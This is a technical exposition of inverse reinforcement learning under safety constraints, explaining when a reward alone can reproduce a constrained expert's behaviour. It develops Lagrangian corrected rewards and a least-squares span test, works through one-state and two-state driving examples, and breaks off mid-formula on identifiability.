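# When a reward alone can reproduce a safety-constrained expert: realizability in inverse reinforcement learning

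## The expert, the constraint and the learner without it

Inverse reinforcement learning, which Stuart Russell introduced in 1998, is the problem of finding a reward that explains an expert's behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down the reward, which assigns a number to each situation and action, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises the total reward. The inverse problem suits tasks where people can show good behaviour more easily than they can score it.

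Driving is the usual example. A driver wants to arrive soon but keeps a distance from the car in front, even when closing the gap would save time. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, describe drivers who have different routes and tastes but share rules of this kind. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe a motorway merge where the right distance depends on speed, traffic and weather. One can treat the distance as something the driver values and trades against time, or as a limit on what the driver will do. A learner that has only a reward can use only the first description, and it is not obvious that a trade-off can always replace a limit.

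Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) challenges a strong reading of this hypothesis by showing that a class of problems which includes constrained ones cannot be formulated with a reward that depends only on the current state and action. This result concerns the class as a whole, so a particular expert in a particular constrained problem may still be optimal for such a reward.

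### The decision problem and its limits

A Markov decision process (MDP) has states $s$, actions $a$, a transition law $P(s'\mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, a distribution $\nu_0$ over starting states, a reward $r(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. For the driver, a state records the positions and speeds of the nearby cars, and an action is a movement of the wheel or the pedals. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Discounting gives a reward $t$ steps ahead the weight $\gamma^t$, and the return of a policy is

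$$J_r(\pi)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The factor $(1-\gamma)$ makes the weights add up to one, so the return is a weighted average of the reward per step.

A constrained MDP adds one or more cost functions $c_i(s,a)$, each with a limit $b_i$. The expert solves

$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{c_i}(\pi)\le b_i\ \text{ for every } i,$$

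where $J_{c_i}$ is the same weighted average with the cost in place of the reward. The driver might incur a cost in every moment spent too close to the car in front. A constraint is active when the expert meets it with equality, because going further would gain reward and the limit forbids it. On an empty road the driver's constraint is idle.

The limit applies to the expected cost. As Liu and colleagues explain, a positive limit gives a soft constraint, under which some journeys may exceed the limit if others stay far enough below it. A limit of zero on a non-negative cost gives a hard constraint, which allows no cost at all. Some papers instead write the hard constraint as $c(s_t,a_t)\le 0$ at each step. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) does this for learners that must infer the constraint itself from demonstrations.

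### Policies as points, the constraint as a cut

A policy is an awkward object to optimise over, because changing what the driver does in one state also changes which states come next. The occupancy measure removes the difficulty. It records the discounted share of time that a policy spends on each state-action pair:

$$\mu^\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

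*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on how far a single reward can replace several, gives the short derivation that matters. Write the expected reward at step $t$ as a sum over state-action pairs, then collect the terms that belong to each pair:

$$J_r(\pi)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t}\gamma^t\sum_{s,a}\Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t=s,a_t=a)\,r(s,a)=\sum_{s,a}\mu^\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)=\langle r,\mu^\pi\rangle.$$

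So the return is linear in the occupancy measure but not in the policy. The same three steps with $c_i$ in place of $r$ give $J_{c_i}(\pi)=\langle c_i,\mu^\pi\rangle$, so the same is true of the cost.

Not every table of numbers is an occupancy measure. The time spent in a state has to come from somewhere, either from starting there or from arriving:

$$\sum_a\mu(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\nu_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,\mu(s',a')\quad\text{for every } s.$$

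With finitely many states and actions, these equations and the condition $\mu\ge 0$ define a convex polytope $\mathcal{M}$. Each point $\mu$ of $\mathcal{M}$ corresponds to a policy, given by $\pi(a\mid s)=\mu(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\mu(s,a')$. The denominator is zero in states the policy never visits, and there the policy can choose any action.

Each constraint $\langle c_i,\mu\rangle\le b_i$ then slices $\mathcal{M}$ along a plane and keeps one side. What remains is the set of permitted occupancy measures,

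$$\mathcal{F}=\{\mu\in\mathcal{M}:\langle c_i,\mu\rangle\le b_i\ \text{for every } i\},$$

and it is convex as well. Lindner and colleagues state the same fact in terms of mixtures: if two policies are safe, so is any policy whose occupancy lies between theirs. One has to be careful about what "between" means. Suppose a driver tosses a coin before each journey and follows $\pi_1$ with probability $\lambda$ and $\pi_2$ otherwise. The resulting occupancy is $\lambda\mu_1+(1-\lambda)\mu_2$, and its cost is the same average of the two costs. The single policy with that occupancy, however, does not average the action probabilities with fixed weights. A direct calculation from the division rule gives

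$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\lambda\,\mu_1(s)\,\pi_1(a\mid s)+(1-\lambda)\,\mu_2(s)\,\pi_2(a\mid s)}{\lambda\,\mu_1(s)+(1-\lambda)\,\mu_2(s)},\qquad \mu_i(s)=\sum_a\mu_i(s,a),$$

so each policy counts for more in the states it visits more often. Averaging the action probabilities of two safe policies state by state carries no such guarantee.

The expert now solves a linear program, maximising $\langle r,\mu\rangle$ over the permitted set $\mathcal{F}$. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* includes the result that one cannot in general recast a constrained MDP as an ordinary MDP with the same states and actions. The constraint can create corners in $\mathcal{F}$ that $\mathcal{M}$ does not have, and the expert's solution may be at one of them.

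### Two learners, one formula

Suppose the learner has enough demonstrations to determine the expert's occupancy measure $\mu_E$ exactly. In practice, it estimates $\mu_E$ by counting. The learner chooses a reward from a set $\mathcal{R}$, called the reward class. For any $r$ in $\mathcal{R}$, the expert falls short of the best available policy by $\max_\mu\langle r,\mu\rangle-\langle r,\mu_E\rangle$. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) builds on this suboptimality gap, which is zero exactly when the expert is optimal for $r$.

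Inverse reinforcement learning picks the reward with the smallest gap. An unconstrained learner compares the expert with all policies:

$$\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\ \max_{\mu\in\mathcal{M}}\ \langle r,\mu-\mu_E\rangle.$$

A constrained learner knows the costs and limits, and compares the expert only with policies that satisfy them:

$$\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\ \max_{\mu\in\mathcal{F}}\ \langle r,\mu-\mu_E\rangle.$$

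The two problems differ only in the set under the max. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if some reward in $\mathcal{R}$ makes the expert optimal, then the solutions of the constrained problem are precisely the rewards that do so. If there is no such reward, the formula still returns a reward for which the expert is least suboptimal, and the only sign of this in the output may be a suboptimality gap that stays above zero.

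As it stands the formula has a silly solution. If $\mathcal{R}$ contains the reward that is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal for it, the gap is zero, and the learner has found out nothing about the driver. Entropy regularisation is the standard cure. It adds a bonus for randomness, with weight $\beta>0$, to the objective of expert and learner alike:

$$J_r(\pi)+\beta\sum_s\mu^\pi(s)\,H(\pi(\cdot\mid s)),\qquad H(\pi(\cdot\mid s))=-\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s).$$

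In the min-max problems, the bonus for $\mu$ goes inside the max. The expert's own bonus is the same for every $r$, so it doesn't affect which reward is optimal, and the usual formula omits it. Anyone who computes the gap from the optimal value should subtract the expert's bonus, because with the bonus for $\mu$ included, the optimal value for a perfectly explained expert is $\beta$ times the expert's average entropy rather than zero.

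The bonus makes the objective strictly concave in the occupancy measure, so each reward has one optimal policy. For the unconstrained problem that policy has an explicit form,

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(q^*(s,a)/\beta\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(q^*(s,a')/\beta\big)},$$

where $q^*(s,a)$ is the reward for taking $a$ now plus the discounted value, bonus included, of acting optimally afterwards. A small $\beta$ concentrates the policy on the best actions and a large one pushes it towards uniform choice. Either way every action keeps some positive probability, tailgating included. The zero reward no longer explains everybody: over all policies it now makes only the uniformly random driver optimal. Liu and colleagues give another reason for the bonus, which is that people are not perfect optimisers, and a policy that spreads its probability describes their lapses better than one that never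 errs.

Even so, the reward is not unique. Take any function $\eta$ of the state, known as a potential, and set

$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+\eta(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\eta(s').$$

This is potential shaping. Along a trajectory the added terms cancel in pairs, because what one step subtracts the next step adds back, and only the start survives:

$$J_{r'}(\pi)=J_r(\pi)+(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0\sim\nu_0}[\eta(s_0)].$$

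The extra amount is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies does not change, with or without a constraint. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) established this in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They also showed that, without further assumptions about the MDP, any other change of reward except rescaling by a positive factor can make suboptimal policies look best. For inference with entropy regularisation and no constraint, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that expert behaviour likewise identifies the reward only up to a potential. Two learners can therefore return very different rewards and still drive identically. Because the formula includes the transition law $P$, the rewards may not be equivalent under a different law.

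### What "realizable" means

Realizability has two meanings in this literature, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) defines both. Reward realizability means that some reward in the class $\mathcal{R}$ makes the expert's policy optimal. Policy realizability means that the expert's policy belongs to the policy class, the set of policies the learner can represent and execute. Policy realizability is the one that matters for behavioural cloning, which skips the reward and fits a policy directly to the recorded actions.

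A policy class can contain the expert when no reward in the reward class explains it, and the reverse is also possible. A neural network may be able to copy a driver's every action even though no available reward, built only from journey time and fuel, makes that driver's behaviour optimal. Or the reward class may contain the right reward, but the car's controller may have no input for the brake lights that the driver reacts to. Leaving aside how much computation each method needs, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour conclude that reward learning is preferable when a small reward class contains an explanation of the expert and the policy is hard to parametrise directly, and that cloning is preferable when a small policy class contains the expert but no reward in $\mathcal{R}$ produces it.

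Reward realizability also depends on the set of policies under the max, and here the constraint comes in. Since $\mathcal{F}$ is part of $\mathcal{M}$ and the expert lies in $\mathcal{F}$, one line of calculation gives, for every reward $r$,

$$0\;\le\;\max_{\mu\in\mathcal{F}}\langle r,\mu-\mu_E\rangle\;\le\;\max_{\mu\in\mathcal{M}}\langle r,\mu-\mu_E\rangle.$$

If the right-hand gap is zero, so is the middle one. The same holds with entropy regularisation if each gap includes both bonuses. A reward that explains the expert to an unconstrained learner therefore also explains it to a constrained learner, but the converse need not hold. It follows that if no reward in a class explains the expert to a constrained learner, none does so to an unconstrained one.

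In the driver example, suppose the reward class contains only weighted sums of progress and fuel use, and the driver's own reward is one of them. A constrained learner can find that reward, because the driver's policy is the best under it among policies that keep the required distance. If an unconstrained learner puts enough weight on progress to match the driver's speed on an empty road, the optimal policy closes the gap in traffic whenever that saves time. If it puts enough weight on fuel to hold the car back in traffic, the car also crawls on the empty road. No weighting therefore reproduces a driver who goes fast on an empty road but keeps the distance in traffic. Adding a term for the gap may fix this, because the class may then contain the corrected reward, which is the expert's reward minus each cost times its Lagrange multiplier (the penalty per unit of cost at which an unconstrained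 optimiser would respect the limit). Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour state that ignoring the constraint during learning requires a reward class expressive enough to account for it implicitly.

### Return, policy and constraint

Whether a learner has succeeded depends on what one wanted from it. Write $\hat\pi$ and $\hat\mu$ for the learned policy and its occupancy measure, $\pi_E$ for the expert's policy and $r_E$ for the expert's reward. Someone who cares about performance looks at the return gap $\langle r_E,\mu_E-\hat\mu\rangle$. Someone who wants the same behaviour looks at the policy error,

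$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu_E}\Big[\sum_a\big|\hat\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_E(a\mid s)\big|\Big],$$

which averages the distance between action probabilities over the states the expert visits. And someone responsible for safety checks whether $\langle c_i,\hat\mu\rangle\le b_i$ for every $i$.

If the learner acts as the expert does in every state the expert visits, it produces the same trajectories, and therefore the same occupancy measure, return and costs.

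Much of the field aims for the weaker goal of matching the expert's return. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) describes inverse reinforcement learning as a game against an adversary that looks for rewards that distinguish the learner from the expert. The learner aims to perform as well as the expert whatever the true reward is. Whether this makes the learner safe depends on the set $\mathcal{R}$ of rewards the adversary can choose from. If $\langle r,\hat\mu\rangle=\langle r,\mu_E\rangle$ for every $r$ in $\mathcal{R}$ and the cost $c_i$ is in $\mathcal{R}$, the learner's cost equals the expert's and the limit holds. If no reward in $\mathcal{R}$ reflects the cost, the learner can match the expert on all of them and still exceed the limit. For example, if the rewards cover only arrival time and fuel use, two drivers can match on both while one of them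 tailgates for half the trip.

Keeping within the limit guarantees little by itself, since even a parked car does so. But the expert has the highest return under $r_E$ of all permitted policies (or, with entropy regularisation, the highest sum of return and entropy bonus), so a learner that beats the expert on that measure must have broken a constraint.

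## How to test whether a reward alone reproduces the expert

An unconstrained learner succeeds if its reward class contains a reward under which the expert's policy scores higher than every other policy, including those that violate the constraint. If the learner uses entropy regularisation and some policy strictly satisfies the constraint, the corrected reward is one such reward. The test is then whether the class contains the corrected reward or an equivalent one, which for a linear class is a least-squares problem.

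### Putting a price on the constraint

Write $f(\mu)=-\beta\sum_s\mu(s)H(\pi^\mu(\cdot\mid s))$ for the entropy bonus with its sign reversed, where $\pi^\mu$ is the policy that belongs to $\mu$. The expert then maximises $\langle r,\mu\rangle-f(\mu)$ over the permitted set $\mathcal{F}$. Collect the cost functions $c_i$ as the columns of a matrix $\Psi$ and the limits in a vector $b$. The Lagrangian drops the limits and charges a price $\xi_i\ge 0$ per unit of cost instead:

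$$L(\mu,\xi)=\langle r,\mu\rangle-f(\mu)+\sum_i\xi_i\big(b_i-\langle c_i,\mu\rangle\big)=\langle r-\Psi\xi,\mu\rangle-f(\mu)+\langle\xi,b\rangle.$$

The last term on the right does not depend on the policy, so for fixed prices, maximising $L$ over all occupancy measures in $\mathcal{M}$ is an ordinary unconstrained problem with reward $r-\Psi\xi$. We call its maximum $g(\xi)$. A permitted policy stays within every limit, so each bracket is at least zero and $L$ is at least as large as the policy's own objective. Therefore $g(\xi)$ is never below the constrained optimum $p^*$, whatever the prices. By strong duality, the best prices $\xi^*$ give $g(\xi^*)=p^*$.

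Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove (Proposition 3.4) that under two assumptions, Slater's condition and strict convexity of $f$, the two problems also have the same solution:

$$\arg\max_{\mu\in\mathcal{F}}\big\{\langle r,\mu\rangle-f(\mu)\big\}=\arg\max_{\mu\in\mathcal{M}}\big\{\langle r-\Psi\xi^*,\mu\rangle-f(\mu)\big\}.$$

The argument is short. Let $\mu^*$ be the constrained optimum. Then

$$p^*=g(\xi^*)\;\ge\;L(\mu^*,\xi^*)=p^*+\sum_i\xi^*_i\big(b_i-\langle c_i,\mu^*\rangle\big)\;\ge\;p^*.$$

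The first and last terms of the chain are equal, so every inequality in it holds with equality. Therefore $\mu^*$ attains the maximum that defines $g(\xi^*)$ and is thus optimal among all policies for the corrected reward $r-\Psi\xi^*$. Each product in the sum must also be zero, so any constraint with slack has a multiplier of zero and does not change the reward.

Slater's condition, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use it, requires some occupancy measure that gives every state-action pair positive weight and stays strictly below every limit. They note that because the limits are linear, a weaker version is enough here, in which the occupancy measure can reach the limits but not exceed them. For the driver, this means some style of driving must include every manoeuvre occasionally and still keep the average time spent too close within the limit. A hard constraint violates even the weaker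 version, because every permitted policy gives the costly actions zero weight.

A strictly convex penalty on the action probabilities, such as entropy regularisation, makes the optimal policy unique. Without one, the expert is still optimal for the corrected reward, but other policies may be too, so a learner with that reward may pick a policy other than the expert's.

With a single constraint, the multiplier $\xi$ is easy to find. The function $g$ is convex, and its slope at $\xi$ is the limit minus the cost of the policy that is optimal for that $\xi$. One can therefore raise $\xi$ from zero until the cost falls to the limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) uses the same reduction for language models. A reward model and a cost model score each response, and a penalty for departing from a reference model replaces the entropy bonus. The paper replaces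 the search over policies with a search over one multiplier, which it estimates from a small calibration set.

### All the rewards that explain a policy

The learner does not need the corrected reward itself, because any reward that makes the expert optimal will do. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe the full set in their Theorem 4.5. Suppose first that $f$ is differentiable. A permitted $\mu$ is optimal for $r$ exactly when no move within $\mathcal{F}$ improves the objective:

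$$\langle r-\nabla f(\mu),\,\mu'-\mu\rangle\le 0\quad\text{for every }\mu'\in\mathcal{F}.$$

Geometrically, $r-\nabla f(\mu)$ has to point straight out of $\mathcal{F}$ at $\mu$. The outward directions of a polytope are combinations of the normals of those conditions that hold with equality at the point. For $\mathcal{F}$ these can be the flow equations, the active cost limits, and the condition $\mu(s,a)\ge 0$ wherever $\mu(s,a)=0$. The theorem is therefore

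$$\mu\text{ is optimal for }r\text{ over }\mathcal{F}\iff r\in\partial f(\mu)+\mathcal{U}+\mathcal{C}(\mu)+\mathcal{E}(\mu).$$

$\partial f(\mu)$ is the gradient of $f$, or the set of subgradients where $f$ is not differentiable. $\mathcal{U}$ contains the shaping terms of all potentials $\eta$. $\mathcal{C}(\mu)$ contains the combinations of active costs $c_i$ with non-negative weights. $\mathcal{E}(\mu)$ contains the rewards that are zero on every pair the policy uses and zero or negative on the pairs it never uses.

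Starting from the gradient, one can change the reward in three ways without changing the optimal policy. The first is to add a shaping term of either sign. This term arises because weighting each state's flow equation by $\eta(s)$ and collecting the coefficient of $\mu(s,a)$ gives exactly the shaping formula. The second is to raise the reward in proportion to a cost whose limit is active, since the limit prevents the policy from incurring more of that cost. The third is to lower the reward for actions the policy never takes.

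Entropy regularisation simplifies all this. Differentiating $f(\mu)=\beta\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\log\big(\mu(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\mu(s,a')\big)$ leaves

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial\mu(s,a)}=\beta\log\pi^\mu(a\mid s),$$

because the derivatives of the numerator and the denominator inside the logarithm contribute $+\beta$ and $-\beta$. Since every action has positive probability, $\mathcal{E}(\mu)$ contains only zero. Other strictly convex penalties can lack this property. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give the example of one state, two actions with rewards 0 and 2, no constraint, and the penalty $\tfrac12\lVert\mu\rVert_2^2$. The optimal policy always takes the second action, and one can lower the reward of the first as far as one likes without changing that.

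For an expert with entropy regularisation, the rewards that explain the behaviour are therefore

$$\underbrace{\beta\log\pi_E+\mathcal{U}}_{\text{to an unconstrained learner}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{\beta\log\pi_E+\mathcal{U}+\mathcal{C}(\mu_E)}_{\text{to a constrained learner}}.$$

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, had already proved the unconstrained case by a more direct route. The logarithm of the softmax policy is $\beta\log\pi(a\mid s)=q^*(s,a)-v(s)$, where $v(s)$ is the optimal value of state $s$, bonus included. Substituting $q^*(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)v(s')$ and solving for the reward gives

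$$r(s,a)=\beta\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

Conversely, we can pick any function $v$ and define the reward by this formula. Cao and colleagues prove that $v$ is then the value function and $\pi$ the optimal policy. They also note that with $n$ states and $m$ actions, a reward has $nm$ entries, while a policy has only $n(m-1)$ independent numbers because the probabilities in each state add up to one. That leaves $n$ free values, one for each $v(s)$.

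### The span test

Now let the reward class be linear, so that it contains every weighted sum $\Phi w$ of $d$ given features, the columns of $\Phi$. Let $D$ be the matrix that turns a potential into its shaping term, $(D\eta)(s,a)=\eta(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\eta(s')$. An unconstrained learner can reproduce the expert if and only if there are weights $w$ and values $v$ with

$$\Phi w=\beta\log\pi_E+Dv,$$

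or, put differently, if $\beta\log\pi_E$ lies in $\operatorname{span}\Phi+\mathcal{U}$. When it does, the min-max formula returns only rewards that explain the expert. Each of these has a single optimal policy, so optimising it gives the expert's behaviour back.

This condition does not mention the constraint. To see where the constraint enters, suppose the class contains the expert's own reward $r_E$. The corrected reward makes the expert optimal over all policies, so for some $v^*$

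$$r_E-\Psi\xi^*=\beta\log\pi_E+Dv^*,\qquad\text{hence}\qquad\beta\log\pi_E=r_E-Dv^*-\Psi\xi^*.$$

The terms $r_E$ and $Dv^*$ lie in $\operatorname{span}\Phi+\mathcal{U}$, so the left-hand side lies there exactly when the priced cost $\Psi\xi^*$ does. This is the condition for a class to be expressive enough to account for the constraint.

If only one constraint has a positive Lagrange multiplier, the multiplier's size does not matter, because a subspace that contains a nonzero multiple of $c$ also contains $c$. Someone who knows the cost, the features and the transition law can therefore run the test before collecting any demonstrations. The learner passes if adding $c$ as a column to $[\Phi,D]$ leaves the rank unchanged. With several active constraints, it is enough for each cost to lie in the column span of $[\Phi,D]$, but only the sum of the costs weighted by their multipliers has to.

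Shaping makes the span larger than the list of features suggests. Suppose the driver's cost is the probability that the gap will be too small at the next moment, and the only relevant feature records whether it is too small now. Write $Z$ for the states with too small a gap and set $\eta=1$ on $Z$ and $0$ elsewhere. The shaping term is $\mathbf{1}_Z(s)-\gamma P(Z\mid s,a)$, so

$$P(Z\mid s,a)=\tfrac1\gamma\big(\mathbf{1}_Z(s)-(D\eta)(s,a)\big).$$

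The cost is a feature plus a shaping term, and the class passes although no feature depends on the driver's action.

Shaping generally can't make up for a small reward class, because it covers only $n$ of the $nm$ dimensions. A grid of 36 cells with four actions has 144 state-action pairs, so a class needs at least 108 features to pass the test for every possible expert. A smaller class passes only if its features happen to capture the right cost.

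### Running the test

With the policy and the transition law in hand, the procedure is as follows.

1. Compute $y(s,a)=\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$ for every state-action pair.
2. Build a matrix from the feature columns and, for each state $s'$, a column with entries $\mathbf{1}\{s=s'\}-\gamma P(s'\mid s,a)$.
3. Fit $y$ to these columns by least squares. A residual of zero is a pass, and $\beta$ times the fitted feature weights gives a reward that reproduces the expert.
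4. If the residual is not zero, add a column $-c_i$ for each active constraint, allow it only non-negative coefficients, and fit again.

The fit does not need the weight $\beta$, because multiplying $y$ by a nonzero constant does not change whether it lies in a subspace. If the expert's regularisation penalises departures from a reference policy $\pi_0$ instead of rewarding entropy, the same theorem applies with $\log(\pi_E/\pi_0)$ in place of $\log\pi_E$.

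The refit in step 4 shows whether a failure is due to the missing constraint. If the residual is zero with the cost columns included, then by Theorem 4.5 a constrained learner with the same features would succeed, and $\beta$ times the fitted coefficients are Lagrange multipliers consistent with the behaviour. If a residual remains, supplying the constraint to the learner will not fix the failure, because either the reward class does not contain the expert's reward or the expert is not an entropy-regularised optimiser under these constraints.

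When the data are exact, the choice of positive weights on the state-action pairs doesn't change the result of the test, but it does affect the size of a nonzero residual. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) weights each pair by how often the expert visits it. That seems sensible here too, because a misfit in a state the expert rarely visits does little harm. The paper uses least squares for a different purpose, though: it places no restriction on the reward and selects one of the rewards that fit.

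For a finite horizon, the policy may change over time, and the formula holds at each step with that step's own value function. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives this in vector form. If the reward has to stay the same at every step, the fit must use one set of feature weights for all steps. Cao and colleagues point out that an arbitrary time-varying policy need not be consistent with any reward that stays the same over time.

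#### Bounded reward classes

Many learners limit the size of the weights. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), for instance, assumes a linear reward whose weight vector has a known maximum length. The span test is then necessary but no longer sufficient. One also has to find the shortest $w$ that satisfies $\Phi w=\beta\log\pi_E+Dv$ for some $v$ and compare its length with the bound, which is still a convex problem. The value of $\beta$ now matters, because doubling it doubles the weights that the same policy requires. The size of the penalty matters too, because a large penalty needs large weights. A class can therefore contain the expert's reward and every cost direction but exclude the corrected reward because its weight vector is too long.

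When a neural network defines the reward class, some reward in the class must still equal $\beta\log\pi_E$ up to shaping. A small residual is good evidence that such a reward exists. But the fit is no longer convex, so a large residual may only mean that training got stuck.

#### Estimated policies

In practice, the expert's policy has to be estimated from data. Cao and colleagues divide the number of times the expert took action $a$ in state $s$ by the number of visits to $s$, and show that this estimate converges to the true policy under mild conditions. Its logarithm is less accurate for rare actions. By a standard approximation, for $N$ independent visits to a state, the estimate of $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ has a standard error of about $\sqrt{(1-\pi)/(N\pi)}$. With 1,000 visits, that is 0.03 for an action of probability one half and 0.31 for an action of probability 0.01. Actions the expert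 never took, which are often the ones the constraint discourages, have an estimated logarithm of minus infinity.

Belomestny and colleagues fit the policy by penalised maximum likelihood instead of using raw counts, and bound the error of the reconstructed reward in terms of the error of the fitted policy. Whichever estimate one uses, the residual will not be exactly zero, so the test needs a threshold. A simple way to set one is to take the best reward in the class, simulate as many demonstrations from its optimal policy as the expert supplied, and repeat the fit. If residuals as large as the observed one are common in the simulations, the observed residual is not grounds for rejecting the class.

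The residual is a better test than a rank calculation. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) use closely related linear systems to determine when experts in two environments identify a reward, and they warn that small errors in the transition matrices can change the rank. Cao and colleagues similarly note that the stability of their own system depends on the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest relevant one.

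States missing from the data contribute no rows to the fit, but their values $v(s)$ remain free parameters wherever an observed action might lead to them. The fit can assign these states values that no reward in the class would produce, so when coverage is incomplete, a clear failure is more informative than a pass.

### A worked example with one state

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use an example that can be solved by hand. It has one state and two actions, the expert's reward is $r_E=[0,2]$, and $\beta=1$. The cost is $c=[0,1]$ with limit $3/4$, so the expert may choose the second action at most three quarters of the time. Because there is only one state, the occupancy measure equals the policy, and shaping can only add the same constant to both rewards.

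Let $p$ be the probability of the second action. The objective and its derivative are

$$2p-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p),\qquad 2-\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Without the constraint, the optimum is $p=e^2/(1+e^2)\approx0.88$, which exceeds the limit. Because the objective is concave, the best permitted choice is at the limit, and the expert's policy is $\pi_E=[0.25,0.75]$.

To find the multiplier $\xi$, we replace the reward of the second action by $2-\xi$. The unconstrained optimum then satisfies $\log\frac{p}{1-p}=2-\xi$. Setting $p=0.75$ gives $\xi^*=2-\log3\approx0.90$, so the corrected reward is about $[0,1.10]$. We can check strong duality with the same numbers. The expert's objective is $2\times0.75$ plus an entropy of 0.562, or 2.062. The dual function is $g(\xi)=\log(1+e^{2-\xi})+\tfrac34\xi$, and at $\xi^*$ it equals $\log4+0.676$, which is also 2.062.

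Now take a learner whose only feature is $[0,1]$. The logarithm of the expert's policy is $y\approx[-1.39,-0.29]$, and

$$[-1.39,\,-0.29]\approx1.10\times[0,1]-1.39\times[1,1].$$

The residual is zero, so the learner can play the second action 75 percent of the time by assigning it a reward of 1.10, without knowing about the limit. Every linear class that contains $[0,2]$ passes here, because that vector and the constants together span the whole plane. A bound on the weight can prevent this match. If the weight cannot exceed 1, the closest the learner can get is $p=e/(1+e)\approx0.73$.

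A class that contains only constant rewards fails because projecting $y$ on the constants leaves a residual of about $[-0.55,0.55]$. Every constant reward makes the uniform policy optimal, so the learner plays the second action half the time instead of three quarters. When the cost column $-c$ is added to the fit, removing the residual would require a coefficient of $-1.10$, but the coefficient may not be negative. The failure therefore comes from the reward class rather than the missing constraint. No reward in the class favors the second action, so a constrained learner with the same class would also play it half the time.

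### A class that fails because of the constraint

A class can also fail even though it contains the expert's reward, as an example with two states shows. At each moment, including the first, the road is equally likely to be empty or busy, whatever the driver does. In both states the driver can go slowly or fast. Going fast gives a reward of 2, going slowly gives 0, and $\beta=1$. Going fast on a busy road has a cost of 1, and the average cost can be at most $3/8$. Since the road is busy half the time, the driver can go fast at most three quarters of the time when it is busy.

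The two states do not affect each other, so the calculation above still applies. The expert goes fast with probability 0.88 on the empty road and 0.75 on the busy one, and the Lagrange multiplier on the safety constraint is again 0.90. The learner has a single feature, which equals 1 for going fast in either state. The expert's reward is twice this feature, so the learner's reward class contains it.

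Because the driver's action does not influence the next state, a shaping term can be any function of the state but cannot depend on the action. The test therefore only needs the difference in log-probability between fast and slow in each state. For the expert, this difference is 2 on the empty road and 1.10 on the busy road. The reward class can only produce the same difference in both states, so it fails. Adding the cost column with a coefficient of 0.90 makes the fit exact, which confirms that a constrained learner would succeed.

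The unconstrained learner ends up with a compromise. Setting the derivative of its objective with respect to the feature weight to zero shows that it matches the expert's overall frequency of going fast:

$$\tfrac12(0.881+0.750)\approx0.815.$$

It drives fast with this probability on both roads. This is too cautious on the empty road and exceeds the cost limit on the busy one, where its average cost is 0.408 and the limit is 0.375. Adding a second feature for going fast on a busy road would fix this, with weights of 2 and $-0.90$.

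### The behaviour is right but the reward is not

If the reward class passes the test, an unconstrained learner in the one-state example recovers $[0,1.10]$, up to a constant. The expert's actual reward is $[0,2]$, but no amount of additional data from the same situation will lead the learner to it, because without the constraint that reward makes $p=0.88$ optimal.

The constrained learner, by contrast, can infer from the demonstrations that the expert would have liked more of the second action, but not how much more. A reward explains the expert to this learner exactly when it makes the second action worth at least 1.10 more than the first. The rewards $[0,2]$, $[0,5]$ and $[0,100]$ all qualify, because they lead to the same policy under a cap of three quarters. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour conclude that an active constraint destroys identifiability up to potential shaping, which entropy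 regularisation would otherwise guarantee when the class is unrestricted.

Restricting the class can restore identifiability for the constrained learner. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that it recovers the expert's reward exactly if

$$\operatorname{rank}[\Phi,D,\Psi]=\operatorname{rank}\Phi+\operatorname{rank}[D,\Psi],$$

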